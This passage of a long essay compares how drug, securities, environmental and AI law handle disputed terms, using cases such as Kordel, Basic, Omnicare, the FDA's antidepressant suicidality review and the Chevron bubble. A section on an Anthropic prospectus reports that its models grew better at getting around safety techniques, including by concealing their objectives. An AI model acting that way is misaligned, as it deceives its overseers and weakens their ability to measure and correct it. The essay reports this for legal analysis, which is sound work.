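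The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issues, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In May, Media Matters (2026) announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. The appeals court therefore never made a final ruling.

An AI developer would need evidence that its speech had prompted the demand, such as officials' threats after it criticised the government. A dispute over the meaning of "safety" alone would not be enough. But a developer with such evidence could block even relevant questions, because the objection is to the agency's motive. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Axon v. FTC* lets the target of a demand bring a constitutional challenge before the FTC tries to enforce it.

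### "We could not have known"

A company that has broken a rule may argue that the rule was too vague to follow. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a law is invalid if it doesn't give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it is so "standardless" that it invites discriminatory enforcement. Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to laws that affect speech than to business regulation, partly because companies can get legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means.

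xAI complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that it couldn't tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal replied that a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He left another question open. AB 2013 refers in one place to data used to "train" a model and in another to data used in its "development", which could include datasets that a developer examined and rejected. He wanted evidence of how the industry uses the two words before deciding what the law means.

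Developers may have more success when an authority changes a definition after the event. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because the FCC had not warned them that a single swear word or brief nudity could count as indecent. If an agency defined "hallucination" in June and used that definition to fine a developer for advertisements from March, it would face the same objection. It could still bring an ordinary deception case if customers had misunderstood the advertisements at the time.

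SB 53 may be open to a vagueness challenge too, because it sets no baseline for the "materially increased catastrophic risk" that makes some incidents reportable. A developer fined for not reporting a borderline case could argue that it had no way of knowing it had to report. That argument would be weaker if the developer had never asked the state what the phrase meant.

### Europe can fine a wrong answer

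The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of a general-purpose model for ignoring a request for information, or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The Commission can impose the fine even if the developer was only negligent. The main US law against false statements to federal agencies, by contrast, requires the falsehood to be knowing and wilful.

The Commission has used a similar power before. In 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had said it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, but the Commission found Facebook's staff had known this was possible. The Commission didn't need to show that the purchase was unlawful.

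In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's top court held that a company must give the Commission the facts it demands but can refuse to answer questions that would make it admit to breaking the law. If courts apply the same principle to the AI Act, a developer would have to explain how it counted hallucinations but would not have to concede that its count was misleading.

A company could be fined for misreporting the definition it used, even though a definition can't be incorrect in itself. If a developer tells the Commission that its testers counted every invented citation as a hallucination, when they counted only invented court decisions, its answer is incorrect. If the testers switched from one definition to the other halfway through and the developer mentions only the first, its answer is incomplete, and it could be fined for that too.

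## Drug law: "intended use" and the naming of side effects

Drug companies have dealt with disputed terms for much longer than AI developers have, and in the United States, what a company says about a product can determine which law applies to it. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines a drug partly by what it is "intended" to do, such as treat a disease or affect the structure of the body. Courts have classified honey, peppermint tea and cigarettes as drugs because of what sellers claimed for them. For example, one brand of cigarette was supposed to help smokers lose weight.

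The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, and its labelling must give directions for each intended use. Cosmetics and most foods don't need this approval, so sellers have a strong reason to avoid having their products classified as drugs.

### Pamphlets that came in a different mail

One way to avoid prosecution was to keep bold claims off the package. Kordel, who wrote and lectured on health foods, sold compounds of vitamins, minerals and herbs through shops, and gave the shops pamphlets explaining what the products did. Prosecutors charged him with 20 counts of shipping misbranded drugs. The pamphlets had travelled in the same cartons as the products in seven of the counts and separately in the other 13, in one case a year and a half later.

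The statute defined labelling as any written, printed or graphic matter on a product or its container, or "accompanying such article". In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what "accompanying" meant. It upheld the conviction on all 20 counts by five votes to four, holding that one thing accompanies another if it supplements or explains it, as a committee report accompanies a bill in Congress. The Court wrote that "it is the textual relationship that is significant". The price on some of the pamphlets made no difference.

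The four dissenters accepted this definition but objected that a drug could hardly be misbranded when Kordel shipped it if the false pamphlet followed 18 months later. They thought prosecutors should have charged a different offence, which covered drugs held for sale.

The ruling closed a loophole but made the law harder to apply, because deciding whether a leaflet explains a product takes more judgment than checking whether it is in the box. An AI law that regulated a model's "documentation" would raise the same problem. Under Kordel's test, a blog post that told hospitals how to use a model safely would probably count as documentation even if it appeared months after the release, while an essay on the developer's values probably would not.

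### A face lift for $2.95

Sudden Change was a lotion made mostly of water and a protein from cows' blood. It dried into a film that tightened the skin for a few hours and then washed off. The maker advertised it as a "face lift without surgery" that lifted puffs under the eyes, but also told customers that the lotion did not change the structure or function of their skin. In 1964 the government seized 216 bottles, arguing that Sudden Change was a new drug sold without approval.

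The trial judge sided with the company. He thought women had seen so many beauty advertisements that they would expect, at most, to look better for a while. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed his decision by two votes to one in *United States of America, Appellant, v. an Article* (1969). The majority considered whether a claim, as "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous" might understand it, promised a physical change to the body and not just a better appearance. Familiar exaggerations such as "moisturize" did not count, because even credulous customers had learned to discount them, but "face lift" and "surgery" suggested medicine.

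Judge Mansfield, dissenting, accused the majority of picking two phrases out of an advertisement that repeatedly described the effect as temporary. He also thought that courts should judge the seller's intent by how a reasonable person would read the whole label, and that the FTC could already stop cosmetics companies from deceiving gullible customers. The objection is strong because drug approval exists mainly to protect people's health, and nobody suggested that the lotion was dangerous.

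Under the majority's ruling, however, the company could easily comply without proving that its lotion worked like a face lift. If it dropped the two claims and made no similar ones, Sudden Change would no longer be a drug, assuming the lotion had no real effect on the body. Cosmetics companies have since become careful with their wording. Many promise to reduce "the appearance of wrinkles", which fits the statute's definition of a cosmetic as something that alters appearance.

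The FDA's regulation on intended use has a counterpart for medical devices, which can include software. Advertising a chatbot as "therapy without a therapist" might make it a medical device, while advertising one built on the same model as "someone to talk to" probably would not.

### What the company knows

If only claims counted, a seller could avoid drug law by making none or by making false ones. The FDA (2021) lists people who tried this, including some who sold synthetic marijuana as "incense" marked "not for human consumption" and others who sold cheap Botox substitutes "for research only". People selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert used no labels. The court in that case said that if the allegations were true, the missing labels might strengthen the evidence of intent, since the buyers plainly knew what the balloons were for.

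To determine a product's intended use, the FDA looks at any relevant evidence, including the product's design, its customers and the circumstances of the sale. The agency often quotes a 2000 dissent in which four Supreme Court justices wrote that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The majority did not decide whether intended use depends on the seller's claims.

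Approved drugs are a harder case. American doctors may prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, and manufacturers often know that they do. An old FDA regulation required a manufacturer that knew of such a use to provide adequate labelling for it. The FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020) describes what companies feared this could mean. With an invented example, the argument runs:

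1. A company learns that doctors are prescribing its epilepsy drug for migraine.
2. The regulation requires it to add directions for treating migraine.
3. Those directions make the product a new drug, which needs further approval.
4. The company is now breaking the law by selling its epilepsy drug, because of something doctors chose to do.

The FDA said it had never read the regulation that way, and in 2015 it proposed deleting the sentence. In January 2017 it decided instead to rewrite it to refer to "the totality of the evidence". Industry groups petitioned against the new wording, and the FDA repeatedly postponed it, then abandoned it and started again in 2020. The final rule, from August 2021, replaced the old sentence with a statement that the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use of an approved drug "based solely" on the company knowing that health care providers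 use it that way. The law firm Skadden (2021) concluded that the FDA had ended up where it started.

The word "solely" preserves most of the FDA's power. If the epilepsy company also pays its sales staff to visit headache clinics, the FDA can use both that fact and the company's knowledge as evidence of intended use. The exception covers only products with approval or some other permission to be on the market, so it doesn't protect the people selling balloons. Companies it does cover know that their knowledge alone isn't enough to establish intended use, but they still can't tell in advance how much other evidence would be.

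The EU's AI Act is closer to the claims-only approach that the FDA rejected. Many of its high-risk categories depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose a developer knows that employers widely use its chatbot to rank job applicants, but its instructions forbid this. The developer could argue that hiring is not an intended purpose. An FDA-style rule would let an enforcer also consider other evidence, such as a built-in template for scoring CVs. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring system can take on the provider's duties under the AI Act, just as FDA rules require a distributor that sells a drug for a new use to supply the labelling for that use.

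### Who names a side effect

In 2003, while reviewing a trial of an antidepressant in young people, FDA staff noticed that the company had labeled some apparently suicidal events as "emotional lability", which roughly means unstable moods. Other trials had the opposite problem. One company had recorded a patient slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt. The FDA decided it could not trust a risk estimate based on these labels, which might hide a danger or frighten people away from a useful drug.

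The FDA hired researchers at Columbia University to reclassify the events. The data came from 25 trials of nine antidepressants, with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17, and drug companies had sponsored all but one of the trials. The companies first searched their databases for fragments of words such as "suic", "overdos" and "hang", and found 114 possibly suicidal events. The FDA did not tell the companies what should count as a suicide attempt.

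The researchers then widened the search to include every accidental injury, overdose and serious adverse event, which brought the total to 427. The companies wrote a short account of each event. Following procedures the researchers had designed, the FDA removed from each account the drug's name, the company's name, and whether the patient had taken the drug or a placebo, and then the researchers removed the original label. After that, nine outside experts on suicide classified the events, with three experts assigned to each. They used written definitions that distinguished, for example, a suicide attempt from self-injury without intent to die.

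All three experts agreed on 366 of the 427 events. They discussed the rest and would have labelled any event they still disagreed on "indeterminate". Four FDA reviewers who did not specialise in suicide later classified a sample weighted towards difficult cases, and agreed with the experts 89% of the time.

The experts found 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had called something else. In one, an 11-year-old had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. The company had labeled this "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". Thirteen of the 26 involved suicidal thoughts, and only one was a suicide attempt. The experts also removed 12 of the companies' 114 events, mostly cases of self-injury without suicidal intent. With the 26 added, the total came to 128.

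The number of suicide attempts fell much further, from the 78 recorded by the companies to the 34 recorded by the experts, counting one event per patient. Labelling events "emotional lability" had made the drugs look safer, but the companies' loose use of "suicide attempt" had made them look more dangerous. An enforcer that assumed companies always mislabel in their own favour would have looked for missing events but not exaggerated ones.

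The FDA's analysis, which Hammad and colleagues published in 2006, used 24 randomised trials, including a federally funded one that had not been part of the Columbia study. Patients on an antidepressant were 1.95 times as likely as those on a placebo to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). For SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, the ratio in depression trials was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68). Roughly 4% of patients on a drug had such an event, compared with 2% on a placebo, so the drugs would cause about two more events for every 100 patients treated. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The new estimates were lower and more precise than earlier ones based on the companies' labels.

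Blinding could not correct every problem. The experts relied on accounts that the companies had written, often from sparse records. The trials had also relied on patients to bring up suicidal thoughts themselves. If a drug's other side effects led patients to talk to their doctors more often, they would have had more chances to mention such thoughts, making the drug look riskier than it was.

### The warning and its critics

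In September 2004, the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, on all antidepressants, Current Psychiatry reported. The FDA required it the following month. According to the National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials*, doctors can still prescribe drugs with warnings like this but should watch patients more closely.

Contemporary Pediatrics' *Suicide in children and adolescents* (2006) reports that SSRI prescriptions for children fell by about 10% in the first year after the warning. Singh, Prakash and colleagues describe research finding that diagnoses of depression in young people had been rising before the FDA's advisory and then fell substantially, along with prescriptions. Critics worried that the warning was leaving depressed teenagers untreated.

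In 2014, Lu and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that poisonings with psychiatric drugs had risen by about 22% among adolescents in the second year after the warnings, although deaths by suicide had not changed. They used poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts because medical records often did not show whether an injury was deliberate. Other researchers replied that poisonings were a poor stand-in and that better data on self-harm showed no such increase, so ten years after the warnings, researchers were again disputing what to count as a suicide attempt.

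An accurate warning can still do harm if it discourages treatment that would have helped, so the criticism does not show that the experts misclassified the events. The FDA's word "suicidality" may have made such harm more likely, because it covers both thoughts and attempts, and a worried parent could easily read it as a risk of death.

The FDA later brought the definitions into data collection. *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments* explains that in 2010 the agency recommended that all psychiatric trials use a questionnaire whose answers match the Columbia categories. Researchers now ask patients simple, fixed questions during the trial, so nobody has to reconstruct years later what a patient meant.

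A regulator could use the same method on a companion chatbot. Suppose a developer reports that complaints about self-harm did not rise after an update. The regulator could take a random sample of complaints from before and after the update, including those the company had filed under "billing" or "account closure". It could then remove the dates and labels and have three specialists classify each complaint. The FTC's 2025 order collected companies' own complaint categories but did not include a check like this on whether staff had used them correctly.

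### Approval before sale

Much of the FDA's strength in these disputes comes from its power to decide whether a company may sell a drug. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, and the FDA reviews the label's wording before approving the drug. Most AI regulators lack this power and see a disputed word only after customers have relied on it. Texas questioned Pieces's hallucination rate when hospitals were already using the software. With a power like the FDA's, Texas could have barred Pieces from selling the product until the company had defined the rate and shown how it was measured.

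Some AI products do go through a regulator's review before release. The FDA reviews some AI software as a medical device, and China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. But drug trials often take years, and a developer may release several models in that time. Approval can also miss problems. The antidepressants had been on sale for years before the FDA found that it couldn't rely on the names given to their side effects.

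### "Healthy" and "natural"

The FDA does not approve most food labels in advance, so its position in food labeling is much like an AI regulator's. It has handled two popular words in opposite ways.

The FDA defined "healthy" in 1994, mainly by limiting fat, cholesterol and sodium and requiring a minimum amount of certain nutrients. A sugary breakfast cereal with added vitamins could qualify, but salmon and most nuts could not. In 2015 the FDA warned the snack company Kind about calling its nut bars healthy, and Kind petitioned for a new definition. The FDA issued one in December 2024. A food must now contain a minimum amount from a recommended food group, such as fruit or whole grains, and stay within limits for added sugar, saturated fat and sodium. An inspector can check this from the recipe and the nutrition label. The old definition was just as easy to check, but for much of its thirty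 years it allowed the wrong foods to be called healthy.

The FDA has never turned its informal policy on "natural" into a binding definition. Under that policy, the word means that a food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people would not normally expect in it. When three federal judges asked whether companies could use the word for food made with genetically modified corn, the FDA declined to decide in January 2014. It asked for public comments the next year and received thousands, but it still had no definition when it revised "healthy". Customers have brought many lawsuits over the word, so judges work out its meaning one product at a time. Some food companies have dropped it from their packaging to avoid lawsuits.

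## Securities law: "material" and the metrics companies invent

Judges also have to interpret "material", a central term in US securities law. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about anything material, but the Supreme Court has deliberately kept the word's meaning open, repeatedly refusing to reduce it to a fixed test. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, expects companies to define the terms they invent to describe their own results, such as "daily active users".

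### How likely and how large

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a shareholder complained that TSC, which was selling its assets to National Industries, had not told shareholders enough about National's influence over it. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. TSC had not mentioned that National's president chaired its board, but it had disclosed that National owned 34% of its shares and had nominated half its directors. The Court did not think the missing detail was so obviously important that the shareholder should win without a trial.

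A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder "might" consider a fact important. The Supreme Court feared that such a low threshold would lead companies to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. After Basic announced the merger, shareholders who had already sold their stock sued. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on its probability and its magnitude. One way to apply this is to multiply the two. In this example with invented figures, Basic's shares trade at $30 and the buyer would pay $46 a share.

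| Stage of the talks | Chance of a merger | Expected gain per share | As a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phone call | 2% | $0.32 | 1% |
| The buyer inspects the accounts | 30% | $4.80 | 16% |
| The two sides agree on a price | 90% | $14.40 | 48% |

Basic wanted a bright-line rule that made merger talks material only once the companies had agreed on the deal's price and structure. Under that rule, with these figures, it could have lied about talks worth 16% of its share price. Supporters of the rule argued that investors would make too much of tentative talks, that deals need secrecy, and that companies need a test that is easy to apply. The Court replied that investors can understand that talks may fail, and that a company can protect a secret by saying "no comment" instead of lying. It accepted that a bright-line rule would be easier to follow, but thought that letting any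 single fact always decide materiality would cover too much or too little.

The Court rejected another bright-line rule for materiality in 2011. Matrixx, which sold a nasal cold remedy, had received reports that users lost their sense of smell. It argued that such reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The justices unanimously disagreed, because doctors and regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. A developer that knew of three severe errors in hospital summaries could not assume they were immaterial just because the sample was small.

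Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion and faces a 2% chance that an accident will lead a government to ban its main model, costing the company $200 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion, or 0.8% of the company's value. The Court has never set a percentage, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the risk is material. SEC staff let accountants use 5% as a starting point for judging whether errors in financial statements are material, but warned in 1999 that smaller errors can be material, for example if they turn a loss into a profit.

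This calculation leaves out most of the harm to other people. If an accident killed 60 people and the developer paid $1 billion in compensation, the payment would be 0.2% of the developer's value. California could regard a foreseeable risk of the same accident as catastrophic under SB 53. The accident would matter to investors mainly because of its effects on the company, such as lost customers and new restrictions.

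### Profit figures that companies design

Many companies publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they consider unrepresentative. Since 2003, the SEC's Regulation G has required them to also show the closest figure under standard accounting rules and to reconcile the two. A similar rule covers documents filed with the SEC. Companies can define "adjusted" largely as they like, but readers can see from the reconciliation what was removed.

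Before its 2011 share offering, the discount website Groupon invented a profit measure that excluded, among other things, the cost of advertising for new subscribers. By this measure it made about $61 million in 2010, while by standard accounting it had an operating loss of about $420 million. SEC staff objected, and Groupon dropped the measure from its offering document.

Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 also show a loss by one measure and a profit by the other. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives the company's operating margin as minus 3% and its adjusted margin as 15%. On revenue of $16,956 million, those margins amount to a loss of $567 million and a profit of about $2.5 billion. Anthropic excluded share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions from the adjusted figure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term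 compute* that charges for a donation-matching programme came to $2.0 billion, which would explain most of the gap.

Rijo also reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing power bought under long contracts. Excluding that expense as well would have raised the adjusted margin to about 44%. But SEC staff consider it potentially misleading to exclude normal, recurring cash operating costs, and an AI company needs computing power to operate.

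### Metrics with no standard counterpart

A user count can't be reconciled with anything in the standard accounts. In guidance issued in January 2020, the SEC therefore said companies should accompany such a metric with:

- a clear definition and an explanation of how they calculate it;
- the reasons it is useful to investors;
- how managers use it to run the business.

If a company changes how it calculates a metric, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and its effects, and may need to recalculate earlier figures. This goes further than Texas later required of Pieces.

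AI developers often report a "run rate", which usually means recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives $67.8 billion, but Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. Both figures could be fair for a company growing this fast. Fortune (2026) reported a run rate of more than $47 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI, and warned that the two companies may calculate it differently. For example, one company might count the full price of sales made through a cloud provider, while another counts only its own share.

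Anthropic also reported "Net Revenue Retention" of about 900%, according to Rijo. The metric usually compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so 900% would mean the group now spends nine times as much. An investor would need to know whether the group still includes customers who left, because dropping them would raise the figure.

### Twitter's daily users

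In 2019 Twitter stopped reporting monthly users and switched to "monetizable daily active usage". This counted accounts that logged in on a given day through a website or app that could show them ads. Twitter explained the definition and warned that rivals used broader ones.

In April 2022, three days after agreeing to sell itself to Elon Musk, Twitter disclosed a counting error. Since 2019 it had let people link several accounts, and when someone used one, it had counted them all as active. It cut its count of active users for the last quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million. It couldn't correct figures from before late 2020 because it no longer had the data.

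The published definition made clear that this was a mistake. Without that definition, Twitter could have replied that linked accounts were active in some sense. But the definition didn't prevent the error, and outsiders didn't learn of it for three years.

In June 2022, SEC staff asked Twitter about a different number, its estimate that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users. They asked it to disclose, if material, how it had arrived at the estimate and what judgments the estimate depended on. Twitter replied that it already disclosed its method adequately. It had people review a random sample of accounts and judge which ones were spam. Five per cent of 214.7 million daily users is 10.7 million accounts, more than five times the error from counting linked accounts, so the reviewers' idea of "spam" could have affected the user count far more than that error did.

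Musk later cited the spam estimate as a reason to abandon the purchase. Twitter sued, and he completed the deal in October 2022 before any court had ruled on whether the estimate was sound.

### What a fund may call itself

The SEC allows investment funds to define the terms in their names, but the definitions must be consistent with plain English or established industry use. If a fund's name suggests a type of investment, the Names Rule generally requires the fund to put at least 80% of its assets into investments of that type. In September 2023 the SEC extended this to names that suggest investments with particular characteristics, such as "growth" or "sustainable". The prospectus, which describes the fund to investors, must define these terms.

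A "sustainable" fund could therefore exclude all oil companies, or include those that cut their emissions fastest if it can show that this is an established use of the word. It could not define "sustainable" as "profitable for at least ten years". Meeting the 80% test doesn't necessarily make a name lawful, because the name can still mislead investors in other ways.

In March 2025, the SEC postponed the compliance dates by six months, to June 11, 2026 for fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets and December 11, 2026 for smaller ones. The exact date for an existing fund depends on its annual reporting cycle.

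This approach would suit words such as "hallucination". A developer could choose between counting false statements and counting unsupported ones, because the industry uses the word both ways. But it could not count only invented court decisions and advertise the result as its overall hallucination rate. A regulator would still have to decide which uses were established, and developers could influence that decision by all adopting the same convenient definition.

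### Optimism, opinion and silence

A company whose safety claim turns out to be wrong may be able to defend it as puffery, which in these cases usually means vague optimism. The defence can be used in lawsuits by shareholders as well as customers. In 2009, a federal appeals court held that JPMorgan was only engaging in puffery when it called its risk management "highly disciplined". A developer could make the same argument about "we take safety seriously", but not about "outside experts test every model before release".

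A 1995 law also protects many forecasts if the company adds meaningful warnings. It doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public.

Opinions get some protection too. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in an offering document that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks from drug makers. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it is wrong. A company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if the opinion includes a false fact. It can also be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful could mislead investors if it doesn't disclose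 that it never consulted a lawyer, because they would expect it to have done so.

A developer that says "We believe our model is aligned" would therefore be taking a risk if it had run no relevant tests, or if its own researchers had told managers that the tests were unreliable. It wouldn't have to disclose every doubt, because investors know that experts disagree.

A company's third defence is that it said nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks used for a high-sulphur fuel oil, and did not tell investors how a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel might affect it. Its share price fell sharply in 2018 when it announced that demand for storage had dropped. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth. The Court illustrated the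 difference with a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake and one who admits only to having had dessert.

Under this rule, a developer that says nothing about hallucinations may face less legal risk than one that publishes a low rate without saying what it counted. Regulators who want companies to define their terms therefore need a duty to disclose as well as a ban on deception. Share offerings already carry such a duty. A buyer can sue if the offering document omits a material fact that SEC rules require, and doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

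### False claims about using AI

The SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that it used clients' data to improve its AI's predictions of which companies would succeed, but it had never done so. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

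Later cases concerned how much work a product did without people. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine. In April 2025, it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, for allegedly raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors, who also charged Saniger with fraud, alleged that contract workers completed the purchases by hand and that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero.

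The SEC didn't need to define "artificial intelligence" in any of these cases, because each involved a claim that records could disprove. The agency would have had a harder case against an adviser that used simple statistics and called them AI. A claim about "automation rate" is easier to enforce, provided the company specifies whether an order counts as manual when a worker corrects one item in it.

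### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026. The next month it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. SEC staff review registration statements and send comments, but they don't approve each claim as the FDA approves a drug label.

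Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. An open-ended test of materiality encourages long risk sections, because a company rarely gets into trouble for including too many warnings. Mowshowitz (2026) still complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus.

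Anthropic warned investors about "safety incidents", including those involving other companies' models. A company benefits from defining the term broadly in a warning, which then covers more of what might go wrong, but would benefit from a narrow definition in an advertisement that boasts of few incidents. An investigator could compare how the company uses the term in each. Curi (2026), in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that on the day the prospectus became public, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in an investigation that also covers marketing materials.

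Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If Anthropic later told customers that it believed a model was aligned, they could reasonably ask how it had allowed for this problem.

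Anthropic relied on a definition of its own for one of the risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework, includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what the company told investors about it in three successive filings:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
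| November 2 | It "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. |

The change in the second half of the November 2 entry matters because courts have held companies liable for presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without a ruling.

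Under Anthropic's policy, one way to meet the threshold is to make two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with a baseline that excludes significant help from AI. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. AP (2026) reported a monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That speedup would not be enough under the policy if it came only from hiring more researchers or buying more computers.

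Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 can decide whether Anthropic has met its own threshold, but it would lead few investors to value the company differently. Under *Basic*, news that the threshold was close could be material before Anthropic crossed it.

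The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. This lets the company act before it measures a doubling, but makes the claim harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing forecasts METR had seen. Under *Omnicare*, investors could still challenge the determination if Anthropic had no reasonable basis for it and had led them to think it did.

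Anthropic can change the definition too. It put three new versions of the policy into effect between late April and early July 2026, and published each with its revisions marked, so an investor can check whether the threshold changed.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. US rules require a company to make such a filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Condon notes that several states subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety days after it filed. Once the prospectus is public, those states can compare what OpenAI told them about safety incidents with what it tells investors.

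## Environmental law: "source", "waters" and "defeat device"

In US environmental law, one loosely defined term can decide whether a factory needs a permit or a family may build on its own land. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a permit for any new or modified "major stationary source" of pollution in regions with dirty air. Congress defined "major" as emitting at least 100 tons a year. But its only definition of "stationary source", in another part of the Act, was any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that pollutes, so the 100-ton threshold could apply to a whole plant or to a single unit within it.

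### Two smokestacks

Suppose a company wants to expand production at one smokestack and put a better filter on another. The figures here are invented.

| Tons a year | Stack A | Stack B | Whole plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| After | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Change | +100 | −100 | 0 |

If each stack is a source, the company needs a permit for stack A and must install the cleanest technology achievable there. If that technology holds stack A to 240 tons, the plant emits 390 tons. If the whole plant is the source, its emissions haven't risen, so the company needs no permit and the plant emits 450 tons. Regulators called the second approach the "bubble", as though a dome covered the plant and only the air leaving the dome mattered.

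The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted both approaches within 15 months. In August 1980 it required a permit for a significant increase in emissions from the plant as a whole or any part of it. In October 1981, under a new president, it allowed states to use the bubble, arguing that the stricter rule discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty equipment. That argument had some merit, because if the permit made the expansion too expensive, the company in the example might leave both stacks unchanged, and the plant would still emit 450 tons.

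An environmental group challenged the bubble, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). The Court set out two steps for judges reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. They first had to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the question and, if it had, follow Congress. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Court deferred to the EPA even though the agency had changed its position, because it thought agencies should keep reconsidering their policies.

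An AI law could leave the same gap if it barred a developer from releasing an update that raised the error rate of its "system". A company with two chatbots might count both as one system, let one get worse while the other improved, and report no change overall.

### Who fills the gap since 2024

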